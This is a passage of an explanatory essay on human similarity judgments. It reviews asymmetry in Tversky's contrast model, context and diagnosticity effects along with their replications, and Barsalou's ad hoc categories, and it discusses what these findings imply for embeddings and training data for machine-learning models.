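People also judge shapes, numbers and colors asymmetrically. Students rated irregular geometric figures as more similar to regular ones than the reverse. Eleanor Rosch found that people preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". When she fixed one color on a board and asked people to place another at a distance that felt right, they put an off-red closer to a fixed pure red than they put a pure red to a fixed off-red.

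Tversky also reanalyzed an older experiment in which 598 people judged whether two Morse code signals were the same. The answers were clearly asymmetric, but nothing in the task made one signal the subject of the comparison. He inferred which signal was the subject from the direction of the asymmetry, so the data fit his theory without really testing it.

### Direction can change the features too

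In the contrast model, the shared features contribute the same amount in both directions, so they cancel. Medin and colleagues doubted this, pointing out that "surgeons are like butchers" criticizes surgeons, while "butchers are like surgeons" compliments butchers. People seem to consider different shared features in each direction, not just weight the same ones differently.

They tested the idea with 36 students and 17 pairs of words, such as cows and dogs. Half the students saw each pair in one order and half in the other. The students rated how similar the first thing was to the second on a 20-point scale and listed what the two had in common. Two judges who did not know the hypothesis then decided whether each of the 2,103 listed features fitted both things equally well or was more typical of one.

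Where the judges agreed, they judged 368 features more typical of the second thing in the comparison and 312 more typical of the first. For example, students were more likely to write that both animals live on farms when they compared dogs to cows than when they compared cows to dogs. They also mentioned high earnings more often when comparing engineers to doctors than when comparing doctors to engineers.

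The difference is modest, and the instructions encouraged it by telling students to consider the second thing before listing anything. Medin and colleagues say that consistent asymmetries also appeared in a follow-up without that instruction. Adjusting α and β alone would not easily reproduce this result, because the students listed different features.

The similarity ratings from the same experiment do not fit Tversky's pattern very well. Under that pattern, the less prominent country should be rated more similar to the prominent one than the reverse. But China's similarity to Korea averaged 12.2, while Korea's to China averaged 11.4. Russia's similarity to Poland averaged 11.2, while Poland's to Russia averaged 10.4. With only 18 students in each direction, differences of this size could easily be noise. The average gap of 0.96 points between the two directions is also weak evidence that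 order matters, because it ignores which direction was rated higher and would be above zero even if order had no effect.

### Is similarity itself asymmetric?

The asymmetries might come from something other than similarity. Carol Krumhansl suggested in 1978 that items do have positions in a space, but that people make finer distinctions where the space is crowded. Two items in a crowded region would then seem less similar than two equally distant items in an empty one. In her model, the perceived dissimilarity of x to y is

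d′(x,y) = d(x,y) + αD(x) + βD(y)

where d is the ordinary distance and D measures how crowded the surroundings of an item are. Reversing the comparison changes the result by (α − β)[D(x) − D(y)], so asymmetry appears whenever one item has more neighbors and people pay more attention to one side of the comparison. The Morse code data also fit this explanation.

In data like these, however, crowded items tend to differ from the other items in more than crowding. For example, they may share more features with the other items. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, therefore varied the crowding directly. In one experiment, 51 Stanford students rated the similarity of ellipses. Nine ellipses were the same for everyone. Three more were close to one particular ellipse for some students and close to a different one for the rest. The extra neighbors had no detectable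 effect, although the density hypothesis predicts that they would make an ellipse seem less similar to the others.

Crowding also didn't matter in two more rating experiments and two in which people judged whether items were the same. It did matter when people had to identify a single item. Corter concluded that crowding affects how people choose a response but is not an important influence on similarity. Crowding is therefore unlikely to explain the country ratings.

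Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that many asymmetries come from biases toward individual items, and that the underlying similarity can be symmetric. For instance, people who hear "leopard" think of "tiger" more often than the reverse, perhaps just because "tiger" is a more common word. Tversky accepted that this could matter when people have to produce a response, but thought it less plausible when they choose from given options.

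These explanations differ more in their psychology than in their mathematics. If the salience of separate features adds up, the asymmetry in the contrast model becomes (α − β)[f(B) − f(A)], which depends only on the total salience of each item. The similarity of a to b is then a symmetric value plus half of this difference. For the trains, the similarity is 2.5 plus or minus 0.6, depending on the direction. The contrast model then requires only a symmetric table and one extra number per item, as do Krumhansl's model and the simplest version of Nosofsky's proposal.

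An engineer could therefore keep an ordinary embedding and learn one extra number for each item. The assumption is testable because the asymmetries have to add up. If a is 1 point more similar to b than b is to a, and b is 2 points more similar to c than c is to b, then a must be 3 points more similar to c than c is to a. If direction also changes which features people think of, as Medin and colleagues found, the asymmetries may not add up this way.

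Lila Gleitman and colleagues argued in 1996 that "similar" is a symmetric word and that the asymmetry comes from the form of the sentence, which makes one noun the subject and the other a point of reference. "Meet" works the same way. "The tourist met the Pope" and "The Pope met the tourist" describe the same event, but the second sounds odd. On this view, "North Korea and China are similar" has no direction because both countries are in the subject.

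Sentence form can explain the preferred wordings and perhaps the country ratings. It explains the block-letter results less easily because there was no sentence, although the standard may have been a point of reference in much the same way. Whether Gleitman or Tversky is right, the practical advice for anyone collecting training data is similar. It is to ask how similar two things are to each other if the model is symmetric, and otherwise to record which one came first.

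Tversky rejected symmetry as a universal principle, but he wrote that it seems to hold in many contexts and "serves as a useful approximation in many others". The small differences in his own country ratings support this. A model that assumes symmetry can still be useful for finding similar photographs, even if human similarity judgments are not always symmetric.

### Asking for the difference instead

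Wording also matters independently of order, although ratings mostly fit the intuition that the more similar two things are, the less different they are. When Tversky and Gati collected ratings of similarity and of difference for 21 pairs of countries, the correlation was −.98.

Choices between pairs did not always follow this rule. Tversky and Gati showed students two pairs of countries at a time, a well-known pair and a less-known pair. One group of 30 chose the pair that was more similar, and another group of 30 chose the pair that was more different. In the first group, 67 percent chose West Germany and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and in the second, 70 percent chose the two Germanys as the more different pair.

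If the two questions were opposites, the percentages choosing the well-known pair should add up to about 100. Across 20 such sets, the total averaged 113.5, significantly above 100. The total was above 100 in fourteen sets, below 100 in five, and exactly 100 in one. The set with the Germanys was among the more extreme, at 136.7.

In the contrast model, this happens because people give more weight to shared features when judging similarity and to distinctive features when judging difference. The students knew many things that the two Germanys had in common and many that set them apart, but fewer of both kinds about Ceylon and Nepal. The Germanys could therefore be the more common choice whether students were asked which pair was more similar or which was more different.

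This could affect odd-one-out data, because people pick the different item and researchers infer that the other two are the most similar pair. That inference can fail if similarity and difference are not opposites.

Suppose a smartphone and a laptop have 14 features each and share 10 of them. A pager has eight features, and the smartphone has all of them while the laptop has five. All features count equally. In the table below, shared features count double for similarity and half for difference.

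| Pair | Shared features | Features only one has | Similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone and laptop | 10 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Smartphone and pager | 8 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Laptop and pager | 5 | 12 | −2 | 9.5 |

Someone looking for the most similar pair would choose the smartphone and the laptop, leaving the pager as the odd one out. If they looked instead for the item that differs most from the other two, they would pick the laptop, because the smartphone and the pager differ least from each other. An embedding fitted to that second choice would move the smartphone toward the pager, even though the person who made it might also say the smartphone is more similar to the laptop.

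The weights are made up, and the 1978 experiments did not use triplets. People might also solve an odd-one-out task by finding the best pair first, which would avoid the problem. Given the correlation of −.98 between ratings, any disagreement is probably limited to close calls, such as triplets of items that differ a lot in how much people know about them. But a model would gain the most from human judgments on close calls, since it probably already gets easy triplets like the horse, the cow and the bicycle right. A simple check would be to show the same triplets to two groups, asking one for the most similar pair and the other for the most different item.

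The check would be even easier with *Aligned Machine*, because its task has the same form as the countries task. The researchers asked the 115 participants only which pair was more similar, not which was more different, and counted a model as correct if it gave the chosen pair the higher cosine. In a case like the two Germanys, a model would agree with most people on only one of these questions, whichever pair it gave the higher cosine.

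### Neural networks with an asymmetric similarity

Engineers can build the contrast model into a neural network, but sets are awkward for training because a network learns through many small adjustments to its numbers, while an item is either in a set or not. In *Tversky Neural Networks*, Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025) have the network learn a list of feature vectors instead. An item has a feature if its inner product with that feature's vector is positive, and the size of the inner product is how much of the feature it has. The network adds up these amounts to get the three terms of the contrast model, and it learns θ, α and β along with its other parameters.

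They use this calculation to replace linear layers, a basic part of most networks. A linear layer compares its input with a set of learned vectors by taking inner products. These vectors can be thought of as prototypes, such as a typical handwritten 7. The new layer instead compares the features of the input with those of each prototype. A single such layer can detect "one or the other but not both", which a single linear layer cannot do.

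The performance gains are moderate. In their conference poster, Doumbouya, Manning and Jurafsky (2026) report results for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained from scratch on a standard collection of text. With the new layers, the model had 81 million parameters instead of 124 million, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, fell from 113 to 104. An image classifier trained from scratch to recognize bird species improved from 62.8 to 65.2 percent accuracy, while results on handwritten digits barely changed.

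The 2025 preprint of *Tversky Neural Networks* emphasized a larger gain on the bird images, from 36.0 to 44.9 percent, when only the last layer of a pretrained network was trained. The abstract of the conference version replaces this result with the 2.4-point improvement from training from scratch. The preprint also includes a case where the new layer did slightly worse, when GPT-2 started from its published weights and used its existing word embeddings as prototypes.

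These experiments measure accuracy and perplexity, not whether the networks' similarities are closer to people's. A layer can improve both measures just because it can compute more than a linear one. Doumbouya and colleagues found that α was larger than β after training, as Tversky expected for people. But the layer always compares an input with a prototype, never the reverse, so the unequal weights do not show that the network would judge two photographs differently depending on their order.

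Asymmetry can arise without unequal weights. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026), a mathematical framework for comparing documents, applies a symmetric measure to what remains of the documents after accounting for a third. Swapping the documents' roles changes what remains, so the result can change even though there is no α or β to adjust. Every comparison involves three documents, so a pair has no single similarity value on its own.

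To test whether any of these measures matches human judgment better than a cosine does, researchers would need ratings of the same pairs in both directions. Odd-one-out judgments and those from *Aligned Machine* can't provide these ratings, because neither task makes one item the subject of the comparison.

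## Austria, Sweden and Hungary: the other options change the answer

The students in the previous section compared two countries at a time, but Tversky also asked students which of three countries was most similar to a fourth. When the options for Austria were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, the most common answer was Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, the most common answer was Hungary. Tversky concluded that how similar Austria is to Sweden depends on the other options, in which case no single value for the pair is correct. Later researchers have mostly found the same kind of shift in people's choices, but some doubt that the similarities themselves changed.

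### The diagnosticity hypothesis

In the contrast model, more salient features count for more. Tversky thought salience came from both intensity and diagnosticity. Intensity, such as the brightness of a light, stays much the same from one setting to another. Diagnosticity is how useful a feature is for sorting the things at hand into groups. The feature "real" is useless for sorting actual animals because they all have it, but becomes useful once the set includes a centaur and a mermaid.

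According to Tversky's diagnosticity hypothesis, people sort what they see into groups of similar things, and replacing one thing can change the groups. The features that define the new groups then become more salient, so people judge things that share those features to be more similar.

Tversky tested this with two sets of four simple drawings of faces. Each set had a neutral face, a frowning face and a smiling face. The fourth face smiled in one set and frowned in the other. When people divided each set into two pairs, they usually paired the neutral face with the frowning one if the fourth face smiled, and with the smiling one if the fourth face frowned. Two new groups of 50 people then picked the face most similar to the neutral one.

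| Fourth face | Chose the original frowning face | Chose the original smiling face |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 44% | 42% |
| Frowning | 12% | 80% |

People's choices followed the grouping, shifting by 32 and 38 percentage points. Tversky also said that the order of the two faces had reversed, but the frowning face had led by only one person in the first set.

For the second test, he made 20 pairs of four-country sets. In one pair, both sets included Austria, Sweden and Hungary, and the fourth country was either Poland or Norway. When it was Poland, 60 percent of one group paired Austria with Sweden, but when it was Norway, 96 percent of another group paired Austria with Hungary. Two further groups of 35 students chose the country most similar to Austria.

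| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country | Sweden's share divided by Hungary's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% | 1.36 |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% | 0.23 |

The Austria example showed an unusually large effect. Sweden's share moved by 35 points and Hungary's by 24, while the average shift across all 20 sets was 9 points, still clearly above zero (t(19) = 3.65, p < .01).

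### Why fixed similarities cannot fit the choices

Suppose a model gives Austria one similarity value for each other country: S for Sweden, H for Hungary and P for Poland. The rule that turned similarities into odd-one-out choices in the first section, known as a softmax, can also turn these values into choices. With exp(S) standing for *e* to the power S, the probabilities are:

- Sweden: exp(S) / [exp(S) + exp(H) + exp(P)]
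- Hungary: exp(H) / [exp(S) + exp(H) + exp(P)]

Dividing Sweden's share by Hungary's leaves exp(S − H). The terms for Poland and Norway cancel, so the ratio has to be the same in both sets. Psychologists call this the constant-ratio rule, which Luce proposed for choices in general in 1959. The actual ratios were 1.36 and 0.23, so S would have to be 0.31 higher than H in one set and 1.46 lower in the other.

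Among people who chose either Sweden or Hungary, 58 percent chose Sweden when the third option was Poland and 19 percent when it was Norway. A model with fixed values has to predict the same percentage for both sets, and the best fit is about 40 percent if the sets count equally. Neither a different measure of similarity nor the extra number per item that could account for asymmetries would fix this, because Sweden's and Hungary's values would still be the same in both sets.

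### The extension effect

The diagnosticity hypothesis also applies to ratings of single pairs, where it predicts the extension effect. On a list of only European countries, the feature "European" has no diagnostic value, so it should add little to the similarity of Italy and Switzerland. If the list also contains American countries, the feature helps sort the countries, so the similarity rating should rise.

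An earlier experiment by Lennart Sjöberg seemed to show this effect. People rated string instruments as more similar to each other when a clarinet was also on the list. But people tend to spread their answers over the whole scale, so adding very dissimilar pairs can raise the ratings of all the others. Tversky avoided this problem by using only pairs of neighboring countries. One list had eight European pairs, another had eight American pairs, and two lists mixed four of each. A different group of 30 to 36 students rated each list on a 20-point scale.

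The average rating was 0.57 points higher in the mixed lists (p < .05), but the pair-by-pair results in Tversky and Gati make this less convincing. Ratings rose by an average of 1.0 point for the American pairs and 0.14 for the European pairs, and four of the eight European pairs were rated less similar in the mixed lists. The rating for Sweden and Norway, for instance, fell from 17.1 to 15.0. The hypothesis does not explain this difference between continents. A different group rated each list, so some of the changes may come from how the groups used the scale.

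If the effect is real, it would matter for training data. Peterson and colleagues asked people to rate how similar animals were to other animals, and furniture to other furniture. Those ratings might have been higher if people had seen animals and furniture in the same list.

### The same shift without a change in similarity

Choice shares can break the constant-ratio rule even if the similarities people perceive stay the same. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995), in *Comparison and choice*, pointed out that Poland may draw choices mainly from Hungary, while Norway draws them mainly from Sweden. The same substitution effect can occur when a shop starts selling chocolate ice cream and sells less vanilla, although its customers like vanilla as much as before.

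*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) illustrates the problem with an imaginary population. Half of the people always find the neutral face more like a frowning face than a smiling one, and the other half always find the reverse. When the options include two faces of the kind a group finds more similar, that group splits evenly between them.

| Fourth face | Original frowning face | Original smiling face | Fourth face's share |
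|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Frowning | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The ratio of choices between the two original faces falls from 2 to 0.5, although nobody has changed their mind. A softmax over one set of similarities cannot reproduce this shift because it treats the population as a single chooser.

Medin and colleagues proposed a strict test for effects that substitution cannot explain. Anyone who picks Sweden when Poland is present finds Sweden more similar to Austria than Hungary is, while anyone who picks Hungary when Norway is present finds the opposite. If people's similarities are fixed, nobody can make both choices, so the percentages of people making each choice cannot add up to more than 100. For Austria they add up to 109. For another set, with Israel as the target and England and Iran as the options, they add up to only 84. A total below 100 does not rule out a change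 in similarity, because substitution may be hiding it.

With 35 people per group, a total of 109 could easily be a sampling accident. People with fixed opinions can come close to the Austria results. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 always find Sweden more similar to Austria than Hungary is, and 55 always find Hungary more similar. Of the 55, 16 find Poland more similar to Austria than Hungary is. Of the 45, 30 find Norway more similar to Austria than Sweden is.

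| Options | Country | Tversky's students | Population with fixed opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Poland | Sweden | 49% | 45% |
| | Hungary | 36% | 39% |
| | Poland | 15% | 16% |
| With Norway | Sweden | 14% | 15% |
| | Hungary | 60% | 55% |
| | Norway | 26% | 30% |

No figure is off by more than five points, which is fewer than two people in a group of 35. This best-known example is therefore weak evidence that similarity changes with the options. The faces are stronger evidence, because their total is 124 and the groups were larger.

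### What happens when people rank the options

Rankings can separate the two explanations. If people rank all three countries by similarity to Austria, researchers can ignore the third country and count how many people placed Sweden above Hungary. A competitor can push either country down the list, but it should not change their order unless similarity has changed.

Tversky reported that the diagnosticity effect also appeared when people ranked the options. But as Evers and Lakens note, he counted only the country ranked first, so a competitor could still take first places from another option. According to Tversky and Gati, the ranking experiment had 33 students in each group and an average shift of 11 percentage points. Austria was a much weaker example than before. Replacing Poland with Norway lowered Sweden's share of first places by 3 points, or one student, and raised Hungary's by 15.

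Medin and colleagues describe a better test by Medin and Kroll. People ranked three arrangements of geometric shapes by their similarity to a target. Only one option shared a certain relation with the target, such as having one shape above the other, which should raise its ranking if the diagnosticity hypothesis is right. People ranked it above its rival 55 percent of the time, reliably more than the 50 percent expected by chance. This supports a diagnosticity effect beyond substitution, but a much smaller one than the results with faces had suggested. Another possible explanation is that people want a reason for their answer, and a relation that only one option shares is an easy reason to give.

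Evers and Lakens then ran four preregistered studies, recording their methods and planned analyses before collecting the data. Participants first chose the most similar option, as in the original experiments, and then ranked all three. In the table, a positive number is a shift in the direction Tversky predicted.

| Study | Participants | Average shift in choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
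| Faces, Dutch students | 254 | −2.8 points | −2.9 points |
| Faces, American online workers | 202 | 18.3 points | 17.5 points |
| Countries, Dutch students | 198 | 7.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Countries, American online workers | 201 | 4.4 points | 1.2 points |

They combined the studies using Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two means in standard deviations. For choices, *d* was 0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.43. For rankings, it was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.25. So they reproduced a smaller shift in choices, but found no clear effect once they removed substitution.

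The interval for rankings also includes effects as large as the average effect on choices, so the studies do not rule out an influence of diagnosticity. For countries, though, the evidence against a large effect is good. In separate groups, the replacement country changed how people sorted nearly all the sets, as Tversky had intended. But the order in which people ranked the two original countries barely changed.

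The results for faces are harder to interpret. Among the online workers, the shift in rankings was substantial and statistically significant (p = .01), but the Dutch students showed no comparable shift. Evers and Lakens suggest that diagnosticity might affect judgments only when people can see the relevant features rather than having to remember them. That would explain why the results for faces and countries differ, but not why the same faces gave different results in two samples. The positive result could be due to chance, or the samples could differ in some way nobody has identified.

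A later experiment found a large effect using descriptions of people. In *Using Tversky's contrast model to investigate how features of similarity affect judgments of likelihood*, Galesic, Goode and colleagues (2018) invented citizens of fifteenth-century Florence and gave each one four personality traits. In 20 sets, replacing one option shifted choices of the most similar person by an average of 22 points. The shift was almost the same when other participants chose the person most likely to be a relative. This experiment does not settle the dispute, because participants did not rank the options and substitution would affect both kinds of choice.

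### When a worse option helps its neighbor

Diagnosticity may also be hard to replicate because an opposite effect, the attraction effect, counteracts it. Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues tested this idea in *Context effects in similarity judgments*. In an attraction effect, an option gains support when a similar but slightly worse one is added. Consumer researchers have found that a restaurant can become more popular when people also see a slightly inferior one. Substitution cannot explain this, because a new competitor should only take votes away.

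In the first experiment, 210 online participants saw a target spiral and chose the most similar of three others. The spirals' sizes went up in steps of 10 percent. One option was smaller than the target, and another was larger by the same number of steps. The third was also either smaller or larger than the target, and its distance from the target varied.

When the third option was closest to the target, people mostly chose it. When it was about as far from the target as its neighbor on the same side, the neighbor lost support and the option on the other side gained, as Tversky's hypothesis and substitution both predict. When the third option was clearly farther away than its neighbor, the neighbor instead became more popular than the option on the other side.

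A second experiment, with 210 participants and vertical lines instead of spirals, gave the same reversal when the third line was longer than the target, but not when it was shorter. Participants preferred shorter lines even with only two options, so the researchers had failed to make the short and long options equally similar to the target. In 2005, Choplin and Hummel had found attraction with lines in similarity ratings as well as choices. The ratings are useful evidence because participants can rate one option highly without having to reject another.

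Yearsley and colleagues also propose a formula for both effects. If A is an option, T the target and C another option, the similarity of A to T becomes

Sim(A,T) + α·Sim(C,A)·Sim(A,T) − β·Sim(A,C)·Sim(C,T)

The idea is that C can help A by leading a person's thoughts to A and then to the target, or hurt A by interrupting the path from A to the target. The parameters α and β weight these two influences. The full model adds the same terms for every other option. Yearsley and colleagues derive it from the mathematics of quantum probability, but for spirals and lines it needs only ordinary pairwise similarities.

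If similarity is symmetric, the change C causes for A is Sim(A,C) × [α·Sim(A,T) − β·Sim(C,T)]. Suppose α is 1, β is 1.2, and A's similarity to the target is 0.6. If C is identical to A, the change is 1 × (0.6 − 0.72) = −0.12, so A loses. If C is farther out, with a similarity of 0.3 to the target and 0.86 to A, the change is 0.86 × (0.6 − 0.36), or about +0.21, so A gains. C hardly affects an option on the other side of the target, because the two are not very similar.

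This rule is fixed in the sense of the first section, because the pairwise similarities and the two weights stay the same while the result changes with the options. The model fitted the data much better than a version with α and β set to zero. But Yearsley and colleagues did not compare it with a model in which people have different fixed opinions, which might explain the neighbor's loss of support. They also did not test it on countries or faces. Their results are good evidence for attraction, at least with simple shapes, but they only suggest an explanation for the failed replications. Consumer researchers also dispute how general the attraction effect is.

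### Choices that go in a circle

Substitution requires a third option, so Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997) avoided it in the first experiment of *Similarity in context* by showing only two. On each trial, each of the 58 students saw a wedge-shaped standard and chose which of two other wedges was more similar to it. The wedges differed in angle, size and redness. The table gives the number of steps between each wedge and the standard.

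| Wedge | Angle | Size | Redness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Each wedge is six steps from the standard in total. A and B differ most in angle, where B is closer to the standard. B and C differ most in redness, where C is closer, and C and A differ most in size, where A is closer. A student who always followed the biggest difference would choose B over A, C over B and A over C.

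Fixed similarities can't produce that circle, because B would have to be more similar to the standard than A, C more than B, and A more than C. Yet 61 percent of the responses followed the dimension with the biggest difference. For 25 of the 58 students, the majority choices on the three pairs formed this circle, and for another eight they formed the opposite one. If each majority had been a coin toss, only about a quarter of the students would have shown one circle or the other.

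The researchers used the first 144 trials to adjust the wedges until the three dimensions mattered about equally to each student, and analyzed only the next 144. Pilot tests without this adjustment found no circles. The other option in view can therefore change the answer when two items are almost equally similar to the standard, but the experiment gives no reason to expect circles when one item is clearly more similar.

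### A third option that almost nobody chooses

In their second experiment, Goldstone and colleagues went back to three options but made one of them clearly worse. The students chose it less than 1 percent of the time, so it could take hardly any choices away from the others. Some of the materials were faces like the ones Tversky used.

Sometimes the poor option and one of the good options shared a feature that the target lacked, such as a smile. Tversky's hypothesis predicts that people would then choose that good option less often, because they would group the two smiling faces together, apart from the target. The effect was tiny and in the opposite direction. Among 88 students, the good option with the shared feature got 50.2 percent of the choices and the other good option got 49.0. A version with 62 students gave 50.2 and 49.2. The difference was statistically significant only when the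 researchers combined the two versions.

When the poor option shared a feature with the target, the good option with that same feature was chosen slightly less often than the other good option, 48.5 versus 50.8 percent of the time in one version and 48.5 versus 51.0 in the other. Goldstone and colleagues attribute both results to the variety within each set. If two of the three faces have the same mouth, mouths are less useful for telling the options apart, so people pay more attention to the eyes. This helps a good option whose eyes match the target's, even if it has the same mouth as the poor option.

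On this account, people still pay more attention to informative features, but how informative a feature is depends on how well it separates the options rather than how well it sorts everything into groups. The differences of one to three points are far smaller than the 32 and 38 points in Tversky's faces experiment. These small differences suggest that a third option that is not a serious competitor has little influence on the choice between the other two.

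### Properties that people notice only when they vary

The third experiment used ratings, so no option could take votes from another. It tested whether people overlook a property that two things share. Suppose figures A and B have different orientations but equally thick lines, and figure C is identical to B except that its lines are slightly thicker. A should be more similar to B than to C, because A and B match in thickness.

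But someone who sees only A and B may never think about thickness. Someone who sees A and C notices that thickness can vary and that these two figures are fairly close in thickness. This may make A and C seem more similar than if the person hadn't noticed thickness.

The researchers asked 98 students to rate such pairs by marking a point on a line, which the computer converted to a scale from 1 to 550. Some students saw one pair at a time, and others saw both pairs together. In a follow-up, 108 students first listed what the two figures had in common.

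| Experiment | Pairs shown | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | Together | 274 | 224 |
| Ratings only | One at a time | 265 | 259 |
| Listing common features first | Together | 278 | 232 |
| Listing common features first | One at a time | 269 | 283 |

The advantage of A and B was large when students saw the pairs together and disappeared when they saw one pair at a time. For control figures whose properties were hard to overlook, the gap was about the same in both conditions, so the change was probably not because people are generally better at detecting differences when they see everything at once.

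In the follow-up, students even judged A and C slightly more similar when they saw one pair at a time, but the difference was not significant overall. It was significant only when A appeared on the right of the screen, a result the researchers explained after seeing the data. So there is good evidence that people can ignore a shared property, and weaker evidence that removing a match can make two things seem more similar. Goldstone and colleagues also chose figures likely to produce these effects, so the experiment does not show how common the effects are.

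### Could people simply differ from one another?

Differences between people can explain most of the country results. The choices in the Austria example fit a population with fixed opinions about as well as one could expect from 35 people per group. In the larger replications, the shift in choices mostly disappeared when the researchers looked at rankings. An engineer could account for much of the shift by using several fixed embeddings, one for each group of like-minded people, without making anyone's similarities depend on the options.

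The same explanation does not work well for attraction. People who chose the largest spiral would presumably have chosen the other large one if the largest had not been there, so adding the largest should reduce the other's votes, not increase them. Differences between people also cannot easily explain the ratings of A, B and C. The two conditions had separate groups of students, but a chance difference between the groups is unlikely to have produced such a large change twice. The 1993 ratings of sunrise, sunset and sunbeam also changed order when people saw all the words together.

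The circles of wedges appeared in individual students' choices, so differences between students cannot be the cause. But a student's attention could vary from trial to trial. Suppose that a student ignores one of the three dimensions at random on each trial and adds up the steps on the other two. Ignoring redness puts B closest to the standard, then A, then C. Ignoring angle gives the order A, C, B, and ignoring size gives C, B, A. The student would then choose B over A two thirds of the time, and likewise C over B and A over C. The observed 61 percent is below that, so random shifts in attention could produce the average result even if the options did not affect attention. One fixed similarity per pair would still be wrong, but because the student's attention shifted between trials, not because of the other option in view.

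The best-supported effects of the choice set are the shift in choice shares when a close competitor appears, the attraction effect in choices between simple shapes, and the change in some ratings when people see several pairs together. The evidence is much weaker for the extension effect and for the claim that regrouping changes similarity. A better test of regrouping would have the same people rank the countries in both sets by similarity to Austria, with enough time in between to forget their answers. Researchers could then compare how many people reversed the order of Sweden and Hungary between the two sets with how many did so when they saw the same set twice.

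## Barsalou's ad hoc categories: the goal changes the answer

In Tversky's experiments with countries and faces, people's answers changed with the options they were shown. A person's goal can also change the answer, even when the options stay the same. Children, pets and family heirlooms seem to have little in common until someone has to decide what to save from a house fire.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou named such groups in *Ad hoc categories* (1983). An ad hoc category is one that people make up to serve a goal. Most people rarely or never think of it, and it cuts across the way properties cluster in the world. Something with feathers probably also flies and builds nests, so birds resemble each other in many ways. Things to save from a fire don't share properties like this. The family dog and a photo album both belong to that category, though the dog has much more in common with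 a stray.

Changing the weights of a toy model's dimensions can reproduce this shift, as with the horse, the cow and the bicycle. Suppose three numbers describe how animal-like a thing is, how much it resembles printed paper, and how hard it would be to replace. The dog is at (4, 0, 3), the album at (0, 4, 3) and an old magazine at (0, 4, 0). The last column of the table uses only the third number.

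| Pair | Inner product on all three dimensions | Inner product on replaceability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Album and magazine | 16 | 0 |
| Dog and album | 9 | 9 |
| Dog and magazine | 0 | 0 |

The album is more similar to the magazine on an ordinary day, but more similar to the dog during the fire. Barsalou's experiments bear on whether people's judgments are as orderly once the goal is known.

### Some things are better to save than others

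People agree fairly well that a chair is a more typical piece of furniture than a bookcase. Rosch and others had found such differences in typicality in every common category they examined. Ad hoc categories could have lacked these differences, with every member as good an example as any other.

Barsalou gave 12 undergraduates eight ad hoc categories, each introduced by a short story. For "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia", the story was that Roy had double-crossed the Mafia in Las Vegas and had to get away. The students read six options, circled the ones that belonged to the category, and ranked all six from best example to worst. Agreement between students' rankings averaged 0.87, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Much of this agreement came from ranking clear members above clear non-members, but students also agreed to some extent about the order among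 clear members (0.54) and among clear non-members (0.37).

He then compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones, such as fruit and vehicles. For each category, 12 students rated how typical six items were. The average correlation between two students was 0.50 for the common categories and 0.56 for the ad hoc ones, which is no real difference. Another 12 students ranked the items, with much the same result (0.57 and 0.54).

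So people who share a goal agree about as much as people judging a familiar category such as fruit. This is encouraging for a context-dependent target, because it suggests that stating a goal makes answers regular enough to learn. But Barsalou tested few goals and picked the categories by intuition. Several of them, such as "things that can float" and "things that have a smell", name a single property and hardly involve a goal. The students also judged how well an item fitted a category, not how alike two items were. Barsalou connects the two by treating typicality as the similarity between an item and the concept of the category.

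### Weak links in memory

Common and ad hoc categories differed in how easily people could call them to mind. When 20 students each wrote down the first four examples they thought of, their 80 answers included about 20 different items on average for a common category and 37 for an ad hoc one. But the ad hoc categories may simply have had more members, so Barsalou also tested memory directly by having 36 undergraduates learn 48 words in 12 groups of four.

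| Groups of words | Words recalled | Groups with at least one word recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Common categories | 58% | 9.42 |
| Ad hoc categories | 42% | 7.33 |
| Unrelated words | 33% | 7.33 |

Even students who had read the names of the ad hoc categories did not remember items from more groups than students who had learned random words did.

Barsalou's last experiment is the most relevant to training data. He showed 24 students sets of four items and asked them to name the category. One set was moving to the remote reaches of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico, and becoming a drunk in Detroit. Half the students read stories first, and the one for this set, about a character named Roy, made the category fairly obvious. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the ease of finding the ad hoc categories 6.33 with the stories and 4.29 without them. With the stories, the 12 students'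 labels for a set expressed just over two different ideas on average, compared with nearly six without them. For sets of fruits, birds and sports, the stories made no difference to how easy the category was to find.

Barsalou thought the weakness of these links might be useful, since someone who thought of emergency firewood every time they saw a chair would be constantly distracted. The links also strengthen with use. He describes work with Brian Ross in which people who practiced for a week formed associations from items to ad hoc categories like those they have for ordinary categories. Two judges with the same goal may therefore judge similarity differently because one has pursued that goal many times before.

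### The best example may be the most extreme one

In common categories, the most typical members tend to be those most like the other members. In 1985, Barsalou tested whether this also held for goal-derived categories, which include ad hoc categories and ones that repeated use has made familiar. Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, reports that similarity to the other members was the best predictor of typicality for categories of objects. For goal-derived categories, two other measures predicted typicality much better than similarity did: how often people thought an item had served as a member of the category, and how close it was to an ideal.

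An ideal is a feature that would best serve the goal, such as zero calories for foods to eat on a diet. Few foods have it, so the ideal can lie at the edge of the category or outside it. Categories that aren't derived from goals can have ideals too. In the 1985 study, both being highly nutritious and resembling other vegetables helped to make a vegetable typical.

A common way to teach a model a category from a few examples is to average the examples' embeddings and accept new items that lie close to the average. Suppose the category is foods not to eat on a diet, the embedding's only dimension is calories, and the examples have 300, 400, 500 and 800, which average 500. A cake with 1,200 calories is 700 away from the average, while a salad with 100 is only 400 away. The method would accept the salad before the cake, although the cake is the better example of what to avoid. This would happen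 even if the embedding matched human similarity judgments perfectly, because the error comes from using the average.

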